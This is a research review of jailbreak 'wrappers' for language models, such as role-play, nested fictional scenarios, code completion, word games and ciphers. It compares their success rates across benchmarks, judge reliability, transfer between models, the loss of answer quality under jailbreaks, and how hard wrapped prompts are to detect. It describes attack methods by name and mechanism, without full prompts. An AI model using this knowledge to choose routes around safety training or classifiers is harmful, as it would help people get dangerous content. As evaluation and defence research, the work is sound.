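Four works from 2023 and 2024 established these wrappers in the research literature, and each reported high success on the models of its time. Later results depend heavily on the model and on how many attempts the attacker gets. As a general guide to how older jailbreaks perform now, Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 14 of them, of various kinds, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026). The most successful had an average success rate of 51%.

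*Nested scenarios.* *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) describes ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a harmful request and places it inside an everyday task such as code completion. The paper reported success rates of 58.9% on GPT-4, 69.6% on Claude 2 and 51.2% on Llama 2. All three rose above 95% when a request counted as successful if any of six prompts worked. The attack still worked on some models from late 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues measured success rates of 79.5% on Claude 3.7 and 68.5% on o1-mini, but zero on Qwen2.5-Max. *TeleAI-Safety* reported 38% on GPT-5.

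CodeAttack, the code wrapper of Ren and colleagues, succeeded on at least 80% of requests with every model they tested, counting only the version that worked best on each model. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, allowed up to 36 attempts per request and found a success rate of 97% on GPT-4o but only 24% on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests with the same number of attempts succeeded 8% and 6% of the time, respectively. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CodeAttack's success rate ranged from 28% on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 80% on Qwen3-235B, one of the newest models they tested.

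In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe CodeChameleon, an attack that combined an encrypted request with a code-completion task and got harmful answers from the models of 2024.

The stronger version of *WordGame*, designed by Zhang and colleagues, succeeded on more than 90% of requests with each of five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, when allowed up to 25 attempts per request. Later tests are scarce. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) reports that word games still worked on older open models, which often broke the rules by discussing the hidden word openly. Results from older models are little help in judging how a current model would respond.

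Some of these figures look worse than others because they are based on more attempts per request. If a prompt has a 10% chance of working and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 36 attempts works is about 98%. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, because a model that refuses once will often refuse again, but a rate for 36 attempts still can't be compared directly with a rate for one. The 24% on Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore a better result for the model than it first appears, since the model withstood every attempt on roughly three-quarters of the requests.

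Fixed disguises rarely work against some of the newest models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) made 46,956 attempts on each of two Anthropic models, using disguises that included encodings, ciphers, split text and role-play. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful. The success rate was 0.17% on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The disguises did not include word games or code completion, so the results don't show that either has stopped working. They do suggest that developers can prepare for a disguise that stays the same.

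Attackers can avoid that problem by changing the disguise. In the same study, Franco had another model rewrite each prompt in response to the target's replies, keeping the promising versions. This succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5. These rates are much higher than those for the fixed disguises, even allowing for the several tries that each search involves.

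## Which kinds of wrapper work best when tested side by side?

Ranking the wrappers by the success rates that their inventors report doesn't work, because the papers differ in almost everything besides the wrapper, including the models, the requests, the number of attempts and what the researchers count as a success.

When Maple and colleagues rebuilt published attacks for the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, they could not reproduce some of the published rates, partly because the papers defined success differently. Some studies count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt at an answer, and some require the reply to achieve the harmful aim. Suppose someone asks for a scam letter and the model writes three vague sentences about winning people's trust. This would count as a success under the first definition but not under the third, because the letter is too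 vague to fool anyone.

Researchers also use different judges. HarmBench, an academic benchmark, uses specially trained classifiers, while JailbreakBench asks a language model whether each reply is safe or unsafe. JailTrickBench checks for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply and combines the result with a language model's score. In experiments for *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that weaker judges often count a reply as a successful jailbreak merely because the model didn't refuse.

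Even with one judge and one model, a single reply to a prompt can be misleading. Angell and colleagues collected ten replies to every prompt and scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

Many attacks were first tested on models that were easier to jailbreak than today's, and an attack tuned against one model may do poorly on others. A fair ranking therefore needs a single study that uses the same requests, models and judge for every wrapper.

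### How the MLCommons benchmark works

The MLCommons benchmark comes closest to a side-by-side test. It uses 264 requests across eleven hazards, which range from violent crime to defamation. To choose them, Maple and colleagues tried about 12,000 public practice prompts on twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. They ranked these by how many models had replied safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of the top 75 for each hazard. Most models handle the chosen requests safely when asked plainly, so there are safe replies for a jailbreak to turn unsafe.

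The eight models tested are all open-weight, so anyone can download them. Maple and colleagues chose them mainly by number of downloads and limited how many could come from one developer. Three are fairly small: Gemma 3n E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. The benchmark doesn't yet cover closed products such as Claude or ChatGPT.

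Each model received every request plainly and then in wrapped form, each time as a single prompt with no follow-up. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but scored only eleven, because they found that their automated judge could not assess one properly. For each attack, they chose the settings that worked best in trials on three models. These were meant to be different from the models tested later, but one was the same Qwen model, so Qwen's results may look worse than they should.

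### Role-play and structured containers came out ahead

Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for wrapped ones. Most of the increase came from two categories. Role-play and templates drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and "wrappers and schemas" 32.8%. "Wrapper" here means only a structured container, such as a data format, that holds the request or dictates the form of the answer.

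Four other categories scored between 12.0% and 14.9%: encoding and Unicode tricks, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and two kinds of perturbation, which change the spelling or wording of a request but keep its meaning.

Matching these categories to the four wrappers is partly guesswork because MLCommons keeps the attacks secret. In the taxonomy by Maple and colleagues, every attack belongs to exactly one category, according to its dominant mechanism, so a jailbreak that gives the model a persona and also encodes the request is counted under only one of the two.

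| Wrapper | Closest MLCommons category | Unsafe replies | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Role-play and templates | 35.7% | Well, although templates needn't involve a character |
| Fictional plan | Role-play and templates, or content framing and deception | 35.7% for the former; the latter has no score | Uncertain |
| Code completion | Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% | Plausible, but the attacks tested may have used no programs |
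| Word game | Encoding or rewording, or possibly the assembly of fragments | 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding and rewording | Poorly |

Fictional plans are the most frustrating case. A story told by a character probably counts as role-play, but a request disguised as research for a novel could count as content framing and deception, and Maple and colleagues had to leave out the only attack in that category.

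The 32.8% is weak evidence about code completion because code wrappers often disguise the request as well, and the benchmark can't separate the effect of the wrapper from that of the disguise.

The top two categories, role-play and structured containers, also probably contain only two or three of the eleven attacks between them. If each attack counts equally, an average of 18.65% means the scores add up to about 205 points. Four attacks scoring around 34% would use up 137 of those points and leave the other seven with an average below 10%, but the other reported categories all scored at least 12%. With so few attacks, a different choice of role-play prompt might have changed that category's 35.7% score considerably.

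### What the wrappers added

Some models answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so a success rate alone overstates the wrapper's effect. The resilience gap corrects for this by subtracting the share of safe replies under attack from the share of safe replies to plain requests. In its introduction to version 0.5 of the benchmark, MLCommons gives the example of a model whose share of safe replies falls from 80% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

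For the eight models in version 1.0 together, the calculation is

88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points

The same subtraction gives an approximate gap for each category, since MLCommons does not disclose which requests it paired with which attacks. Role-play and templates added about 24.6 points to the plain rate of 11.08%, and structured containers added about 21.7. The other four categories, including encoding, added only 0.9 to 3.8 points.

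Most of the average gap comes from the three small models. Their mean gap was about 21 points, and the mean across all eight models was 7.57, so the mean for the five larger ones must be about −0.5. The attacks therefore made almost no difference to the larger models on average. Maple and colleagues call the comparison by size preliminary because it involves so few models. The tuning may also have contributed to the difference between small and large models, since two of the three models used to choose the settings had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

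The ranking is also limited because its category scores are averages over all eight models, and MLCommons withholds the scores for individual models. Role-play's lead may come largely from the three small models.

Version 0.5 tested 39 models on text prompts, and the average gap was 19.8 points. The fall to 7.57 does not show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the versions.

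The gap also varied by hazard:

| Hazard | Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, wrapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
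| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The gaps were largest for the hazards that models refused most reliably when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues say this is because these hazards have the most refusal behaviour to get around. The plain rates rest on small numbers, though. Each hazard has 192 plain replies (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe replies.

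The rates for wrapped requests are similar across hazards, all between about 15% and 23%. A jailbreak that works on a model may work for almost any subject. But a judge that wrongly flagged a steady share of odd-looking replies would also make the rates more similar.

### Three models did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies to wrapped requests than to plain ones. GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. Robustness, which Maple and colleagues list as a possible reason for the negative gaps, would better explain a gap of zero, because a model that ignored the wrapper and judged only the request would do equally well in both tests. Something about the wrapper must have made the three models with negative gaps safer, or made them look safer.

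The models may have failed to understand the wrapped prompts, as happens below the capability threshold. This seems unlikely for most of the attacks, because these models are among the most capable in the test, and much smaller ones evidently understood enough to give unsafe replies.

The judge may have missed harm in replies that were themselves encoded or oddly formatted. Only a capable model can write an encoded harmful reply, so this error would make the larger models in particular look safer than they are.

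A third possibility is that the models refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train a model to reject such prompts even when the request inside is harmless. The result for sexual content fits this explanation quite well. Models are fairly permissive about plain requests for such content, and a wrapper that looks like a jailbreak could make them refuse some requests they would otherwise answer.

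Such refusals aren't necessarily a mistake. If a request is borderline, the effort someone made to wrap it is some evidence about what they want. But a model that refuses because of the wrapper's form isn't protected against a wrapper it has never seen. Testing harmless requests in the same wrappers would show whether this is happening, as it does with word games. Maple and colleagues say that in future work they may test separately for refusals triggered by the wrapper and by the request.

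Chance could also produce a small negative gap, because each model gave only 264 plain replies. If 11% of them (29 replies) were unsafe, the standard error would be about two percentage points.

### Can the judge's error rates be right?

Language models checked each reply for a refusal, decoded it if necessary, and then gave it two scores from 0 to 2. One score measures how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures how much the reply helps someone carry it out. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either score makes the reply unsafe. For the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the score for practical help counts.

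This rule may raise the rate for role-play. A villain who praises a crime and urges others to join in can score a 2 for making it seem acceptable, even if he doesn't explain how to commit it, while neutral storytelling scores only a 1. An encoded request gives the model no particular reason to adopt a villain's attitude, so role-play gives the model an extra way to fail the test.

Maple and colleagues checked the judge against 859 replies that people had labelled. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40 and agreed well on whether a reply was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88. They agreed less about acceptability (0.54) and practical help (0.63). One reviewer labelled the rest. Against these labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

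The second error rate cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. Let p be the true share of unsafe replies. If both error rates held, the share of replies that the judge flagged would be

0.836p + 0.379(1 − p) = 0.379 + 0.457p

The judge would flag 37.9% of replies even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. Solving the equation for the true unsafe share therefore gives about −42%, which is impossible. Even in role-play, the category with the highest share of flagged replies, the judge flagged only 35.7%, which is also below 37.9%.

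The real false-flag rate in the benchmark must therefore be much lower. It can't exceed 18.65% as long as the judge flagged unsafe replies at least as often as safe ones. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's typical reply. They came from only 15 requests, ten attacks and twelve models, and didn't include two attacks that Maple and colleagues added later.

Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the headline result, and the plausible corrections differ widely. If the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, the true share of unsafe replies under attack would be 17.4%. That share would fall to 11.8% if the judge wrongly flagged 10% of safe replies, and to 5.3% if it wrongly flagged 15%. Maple and colleagues themselves warn against treating the error rates as precise.

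This problem could also affect the resilience gap, even though the same judge scored both sets of replies, because replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge than replies to plain requests. If the false-flag rate was about eight points higher for jailbreak replies, that would produce the whole average gap of 7.57 points without any change in how the models behaved.

If the judge's error rates were the same in every category, the ranking would be right and the true differences would be larger than the reported ones. If the error rates differed by category, the ranking could be wrong. Suppose the true unsafe share was 12% for both role-play and an encoding category that scored 13%, and that the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies in each. To produce the reported scores, it would have to wrongly flag about 29% of the safe role-play replies but only 3% of the safe replies to encoded requests.

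That would be a big difference, but it is possible for a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies in another sample. The likely mistakes would also help produce the observed lead, since a character's nasty tone could cause false flags and an encoded reply could hide real harm. Role-play and structured containers probably do work better than the rest, because so large a difference in errors would be surprising, but the size of their lead is doubtful. The 2.9-point difference between role-play and structured containers is too small to support any conclusion.

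### What 48 students found

The red-teaming challenge run by Giarrusso and colleagues is a useful check because people wrote most of the attacks by hand. The 48 students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, and most of them wrote in Italian. Their conversations averaged about three attacking prompts, whereas the MLCommons test used single prompts. The attacks succeeded in 185 of the 1,364 conversations.

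Impersonation and fictional scenarios were the most popular family, appearing in 696 conversations (51%) and succeeding in 15.1% of those. Encoding and obfuscation appeared in 139 conversations and succeeded in 9.4%, the lowest rate of the seven families. Students who used no technique succeeded in 6.4% of 110 conversations. Encoding therefore did 3 percentage points better than a plain request and impersonation almost 9, the same order as in the MLCommons results.

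Popularity was a poor guide to success. Techniques that corrupt the conversation, for example by planting false facts or escalating gradually, had the highest success rate of the seven families, at 17.2%. Ready-made triggers that other researchers had found by automated search did better, at 23.5%, though students tried them in only 51 conversations. The family that includes indirect requests for code reached 13.1%, but it also covers distractions and very long prompts, so this isn't a result for code completion.

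The differences are small enough that the results could easily have been different. Eight more successes with encoding would have brought it level with impersonation. The families also overlap, because students combined techniques and the researchers gave most conversations several labels. The successes listed by category add up to 330, although only 185 conversations succeeded. A successful conversation that used both a persona and a false fact counts towards both families, and nobody can tell which technique made it succeed.

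A successful attempt did not always produce harmful content, either. Some of the nine tasks asked students to extract a hidden word or part of the model's instructions, or to make the model state falsehoods. The task of getting around an arbitrary restriction had a success rate of 48%, far above the others. A technique could therefore do well because students used it often on that task.

Success rates varied within the impersonation family. Presenting a request as research or another innocent activity was the only technique to succeed at least once on all nine tasks. DAN prompts, the persona prompts that circulated in 2023, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, about twice the family's average rate. They combine a fictional frame with instructions that make the model's goals conflict, which may be why they did better than a persona alone.

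### Which prompts work on more than one model?

Very different patterns across models can produce the same average. An attack that always works on one of eight models and never on the other seven averages 12.5%, the same as an attack that works one time in eight on all of them. A defender would want to know which pattern produced the low scores for encoding. The MLCommons results don't show this, but research on whether a prompt that jailbreaks one model also jailbreaks another (known as transfer) provides some evidence.

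Angell and colleagues tested whether models that process text in similar ways are jailbroken by the same prompts. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. To measure similarity, they recorded each model's activations for 10,000 harmless instructions and found, for each instruction, the 100 others with the most similar activations. Two models count as similar if their sets of neighbours largely overlap.

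The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, but no highly similar pair had weak transfer. The published version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds a comparison of techniques and finds that persona prompts transfer far more often than cipher prompts. It attributes the difference to natural-language prompts exploiting representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on a particular model's quirks.

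To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests to keep it safe. Afterwards, the two models represented text more similarly, and jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator worked better on the model it had copied. This happened with all three pairs they tested, even though the imitator had never seen the other model's answers to harmful requests.

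The experiment supports the idea that shared representations matter, but it doesn't establish why ciphers transfer badly. The 20 models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest were probably not capable enough to decode most ciphers, whatever representations they shared with the larger ones. Persona prompts need no decoding, so this limitation doesn't affect them.

Either way, averaging results over a mixed group of models favors persona prompts. The low average for encoding in the MLCommons results doesn't rule out a serious weakness in one or two models, and a developer's own model could be one of them.

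## How much does the wrapper reduce the quality of the answer?

A jailbreak that works on several models may still get poor answers from all of them. Many success rates measure only how often a model gave a harmful reply, but an attacker who wants instructions also needs them to be specific and correct. A wrapper can make them less so, because the model has to decode a message or stay in character as well as answer the question.

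### An answer can be useless without being a refusal

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. As an example, they gave the opening of a reply about making a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and got replies that started in much the same way. But the rest was generic advice to make a plan, collect materials, put the pieces together and test the result.

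Souly and colleagues blame such overestimates largely on the habit of counting every non-refusal as a success. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, combines 313 forbidden requests with a language model that acts as the judge. The judge notes whether a reply is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

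where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A persuasive but vague reply, rated 4 for convincing and 2 for specific, would score (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. Neither rating directly measures whether the facts are right.

*How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of scoring replies with five people's ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for stock refusal phrases overstated the human ratings by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated them by 0.01. Of the 37 attacks tested, many with published success rates near 100% scored below 0.2. On GPT-4o, the only attacks to average more than 0.37 were PAIR and a related group, all of which use another model to rewrite the request.

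A low score can mean that the model refused or that it answered badly. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues tried the attacks on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests because its developers removed its safety training, so any drop in its score had to come from worse answers. They also put harmless exam questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, into the same wrappers and gave them to GPT-4o. It normally got 75% right, but it got less than 15% right under every version of the Base64 attack. Guessing among the four options would get about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

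In both experiments, the attacks that drew the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to reduce the quality of the answers most. Souly and colleagues conclude that willingness trades off against ability. However, they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, the method that had performed worst against the human ratings. A model that answers an encoded question with gibberish counts as willing by that method and also gives a bad answer, so some of the apparent trade-off may come from counting the same failure twice.

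Judging replies by their usefulness has since become more common. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts replies into rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. This makes a large difference in one dataset used in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight attacks, including code wrappers and layered fictional scenes. None of the replies is an explicit refusal, but human annotators labeled only 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT matched these labels 93% of the time, the second-highest rate among the six automated judges that Mu compared.

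### How to measure the loss safely

Checking whether an answer is correct requires questions with known answers. An answer key for bomb-making would be dangerous to write, and few researchers would be qualified to do it. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions and then jailbreaking those models.

The researchers made the models refuse in three ways. The simplest was a system message telling the model not to answer questions about biology or mathematics. The second was further training on examples of refusals. The third, used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, relied on the model's existing safety training. They reworded maths problems to mention something sinister, so that a sum about apples became a sum about bombs with the same answer. Because odd wording alone might confuse a model, they also wrote versions about unicorns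 and other harmless oddities, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of normal accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy through the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so a refusal lowers the success rate but doesn't raise the jailbreak tax.

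The eight attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. When PAIR rewrote the prompts, the model solved only about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. The largest relative loss in any of the tests was 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, reduced accuracy only slightly, but it worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. A plain instruction that cancelled the ban on the topic didn't reduce accuracy at all, so making the model refuse hadn't damaged its knowledge.

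Nikolić and colleagues, unlike Souly and colleagues, found no clear relationship between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar attack got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, and the loss of accuracy reached 26%. The loss wasn't consistently larger on harder maths problems either.

PAIR was among the best attacks on StrongREJECT but the worst for maths. These results are compatible because StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, and a wrong answer can be both. Rewriting a prompt is also riskier in maths, because losing one number can change the problem completely, whereas a request for a scam letter can be reworded a good deal and still ask for the same thing. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, but this may not always have worked.

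### Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions

In January 2026, Anthropic published results for two attacks that split a request into pieces and disguise the reply, much as some code wrappers do. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested them with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, so the taxes were

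(74.2 − 32.3) / 74.2 ≈ 56%

(74.2 − 49) / 74.2 ≈ 34%

These percentages probably understate the damage, because each question has four options and guessing would get about 25% right. An attacker who needs written instructions has no list of options to guess from. Opus 4 normally scores 49.2 points above guessing, and the more damaging attack removed 41.9 of those points, or 85%, leaving a score of 32.3%.

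### Newer models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found roughly the same loss of answer quality in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported that the loss shrank as Anthropic's models became more capable.

The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks. Nineteen used ciphers, and nine used other techniques such as role-play, injected instructions and machine-generated strings of text. Most came from experienced testers attacking Anthropic's products, and the rest from published research. The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology: GPQA Diamond, the biology part of WMDP, a virology test, and two tests of laboratory work, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios.

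Attackers would presumably try several ways of asking, so Zhu and colleagues tried ten for every combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak, and kept the best result. They did the same for the normal accuracy. The ten included having the model decode the question before answering it and having it criticise its own first answer. They tested five Claude models, and ran Opus 4.6 a second time with its thinking effort set to maximum.

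The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a jailbreak, then the average percentage across the 28 jailbreaks. The last column shows the average relative loss over all five benchmarks, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | WMDP biology | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 57.6 → 39.7 | 33.1% |
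| Sonnet 4 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9 → 87.8 | 92.4 → 87.3 | 97.0 → 73.2 | 7.7% |

Thinking made more difference than the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking also did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. For someone judging the danger, that comparison may matter more than the accuracy lost to the jailbreak, because a strong model that loses a little accuracy can still be more useful to an attacker than a weaker model that loses none.

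Even the 7.7% average loss may be too high. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from CloningScenarios, and without that benchmark the average would be about 3.5%. The normal scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of one thirty-third, so it apparently has only 33 questions, each worth three percentage points. The 97% is also the best score from ten ways of asking, and with so few questions it may be partly luck.

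Nikolić and colleagues may have seen no benefit from larger models because they used different attacks from Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues put each question into a fixed template, either word for word or in a cipher, so a capable model could recover the full question. If a rewriting attack like PAIR drops a detail, no model can recover it. The loss of quality from rewriting may therefore persist in newer models, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

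### Ciphers cost more than role-play

Ciphers greatly reduced the quality of the weaker models' answers, and the loss shrank gradually as capability rose. In the role-play and injected-instruction examples that Zhu and colleagues single out, the loss fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%. Decoding explains much of the difference. When the researchers examined three of the models' answers to GPQA questions, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

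Base64 sharply lowered GPT-4o's exam results in 2024, but Base64 and Morse code now barely reduce the quality of answers from the more capable Claude models. A few elaborate ciphers still reduce it substantially for every model.

Longer wrappers also tend to come with a larger loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues compared the number of tokens each jailbreak added to the question with the drop in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean that ranking the jailbreaks by length and by lost accuracy gave the same order. It was 0.59 among ciphers alone and 0.72 among the other attacks, so the result doesn't just reflect ciphers being long. How unusual the text looked made no significant difference. A long, intricate role-play could therefore reduce accuracy more than a short cipher, although a correlation can't show that the length itself causes the loss.

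The wrapper seems to reduce answer quality more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions that only need recall. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP, where reasoning before answering hardly helps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the wrapper uses capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up. They treat the pattern as suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in other ways.

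### What follows for the four wrappers

None of these studies compared the four wrappers directly, so most of what can be said about them is inference.

The evidence is best for role-play, which probably reduces the quality of a capable model's answer only slightly as long as the question stays intact. However, none of the 28 jailbreaks used a persona on its own. Framing can also cause a larger loss, as one jailbreak that presented the question as part of an official security exercise reduced accuracy by 10% to 14% on two of the newer models.

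A fictional plan also leaves the question readable, and a short scene adds few tokens, which suggests a similarly small loss of quality. But multiple-choice tests wouldn't measure any quality lost when the model writes a scene instead of picking an answer. The model may know the correct procedure and still skip steps or make up plausible ones, because a story only has to sound right.

Word games should need far less decoding than a full cipher, so they probably reduce the quality of a strong model's answers only slightly on average. But each answer may either lose no quality or be useless, because a model that infers the wrong word will write a fluent answer to a different question.

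The loss from code completion is the hardest to predict. It may be close to that of role-play if the request is in plain English, but once the request is split into pieces, the 34% and 56% losses on Claude Opus 4 are a better guide, at least for models of that generation. One of the 28 jailbreaks scatters parts of the question through source code, but Zhu and colleagues class it as a cipher, and their catalogue lists none that asks the model to finish a program. An answer written as code may also be terser than one in prose, which again wouldn't show up in a multiple-choice score.

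### Why the tax is a poor safeguard

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbroken answers being too poor to use when they write a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. The average loss of quality is shrinking as models improve, and an attacker can choose a jailbreak with a smaller loss than average. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, uses an automated search to find text to put in front of the question and leaves the question itself unchanged. Under this attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy at maximum thinking, and the attack also evaded Anthropic's classifiers.

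The best evidence that the wrapper can greatly reduce quality comes from longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues tried nine of the jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, working as an agent that could search the web and delegate parts of a biology task. Performance fell by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice tests, and one attack that used no cipher reduced it by 75.6%. However, the researchers had adapted the attacks to agents in only one way, and someone with more time might find a version that does less damage to performance.

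The study also has limits that could matter for a safety case. It covers one family of models, and most of its jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also assume that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones. They recommend that developers test the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task before counting on bad answers to reduce the risk.

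## Are wrapped requests really easy to spot?

Papers that present a new jailbreak often describe older ones as easy to spot. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) argues that defenders can blacklist handwritten jailbreak prompts because there are only so many, and that they might recognise PAIR's prompts by their unnatural length. Takemoto's own attack produces shorter prompts, so the comparison partly serves to promote it. Takemoto didn't test either idea on a real filter.

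Researchers who work on defences tend to say the opposite. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) describes fluent, reframed requests as difficult to detect with standard methods, then introduces a detector for them. Neither claim is worth much without measurements, because a new attack looks better if its rivals are easy to catch, and a new detector looks better if the existing ones fail.

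It also matters whether the defender is trying to spot the wrapper or the request inside it. Anyone can see that a word game is a puzzle, even if they can't tell what it hides. A villain's scheme may state the request openly and still look like ordinary thriller writing.

### Extra length

Takemoto counted the words that PAIR and the new attack, which makes short rewrites, added to questions on which both had succeeded.

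| Model | Words added by PAIR, mean (median) | Words added by short rewrites, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1 (20.0) | 2.5 (2.0) |
| GPT-4 | 41.5 (52.0) | 7.9 (5.0) |
| Gemini-Pro | 38.1 (34.5) | 19.8 (13.0) |

PAIR sometimes added nothing, probably because the model would answer the plain question. This may be why its mean on GPT-4 is lower than its median.

PAIR's additions are large compared with a short question, but a filter receives only the finished prompt. For GPT-4, PAIR would typically turn a 15-word question into a prompt of 55 to 70 words, which is shorter than many emails people paste into a chatbot.

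Some wrappers are much longer. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the median jailbreak added 1,326 tokens to a question from the biology part of WMDP and 2,226 to one from GPQA Diamond. Most of those jailbreaks use ciphers, which can turn one letter into several tokens, so these figures are a poor guide to the length of role-play wrappers. A thousand extra tokens isn't suspicious in itself, since people send chatbots contracts, essays and whole programs. Length would be most useful as a warning sign to a company whose users normally ask short questions.

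### Repeated wording

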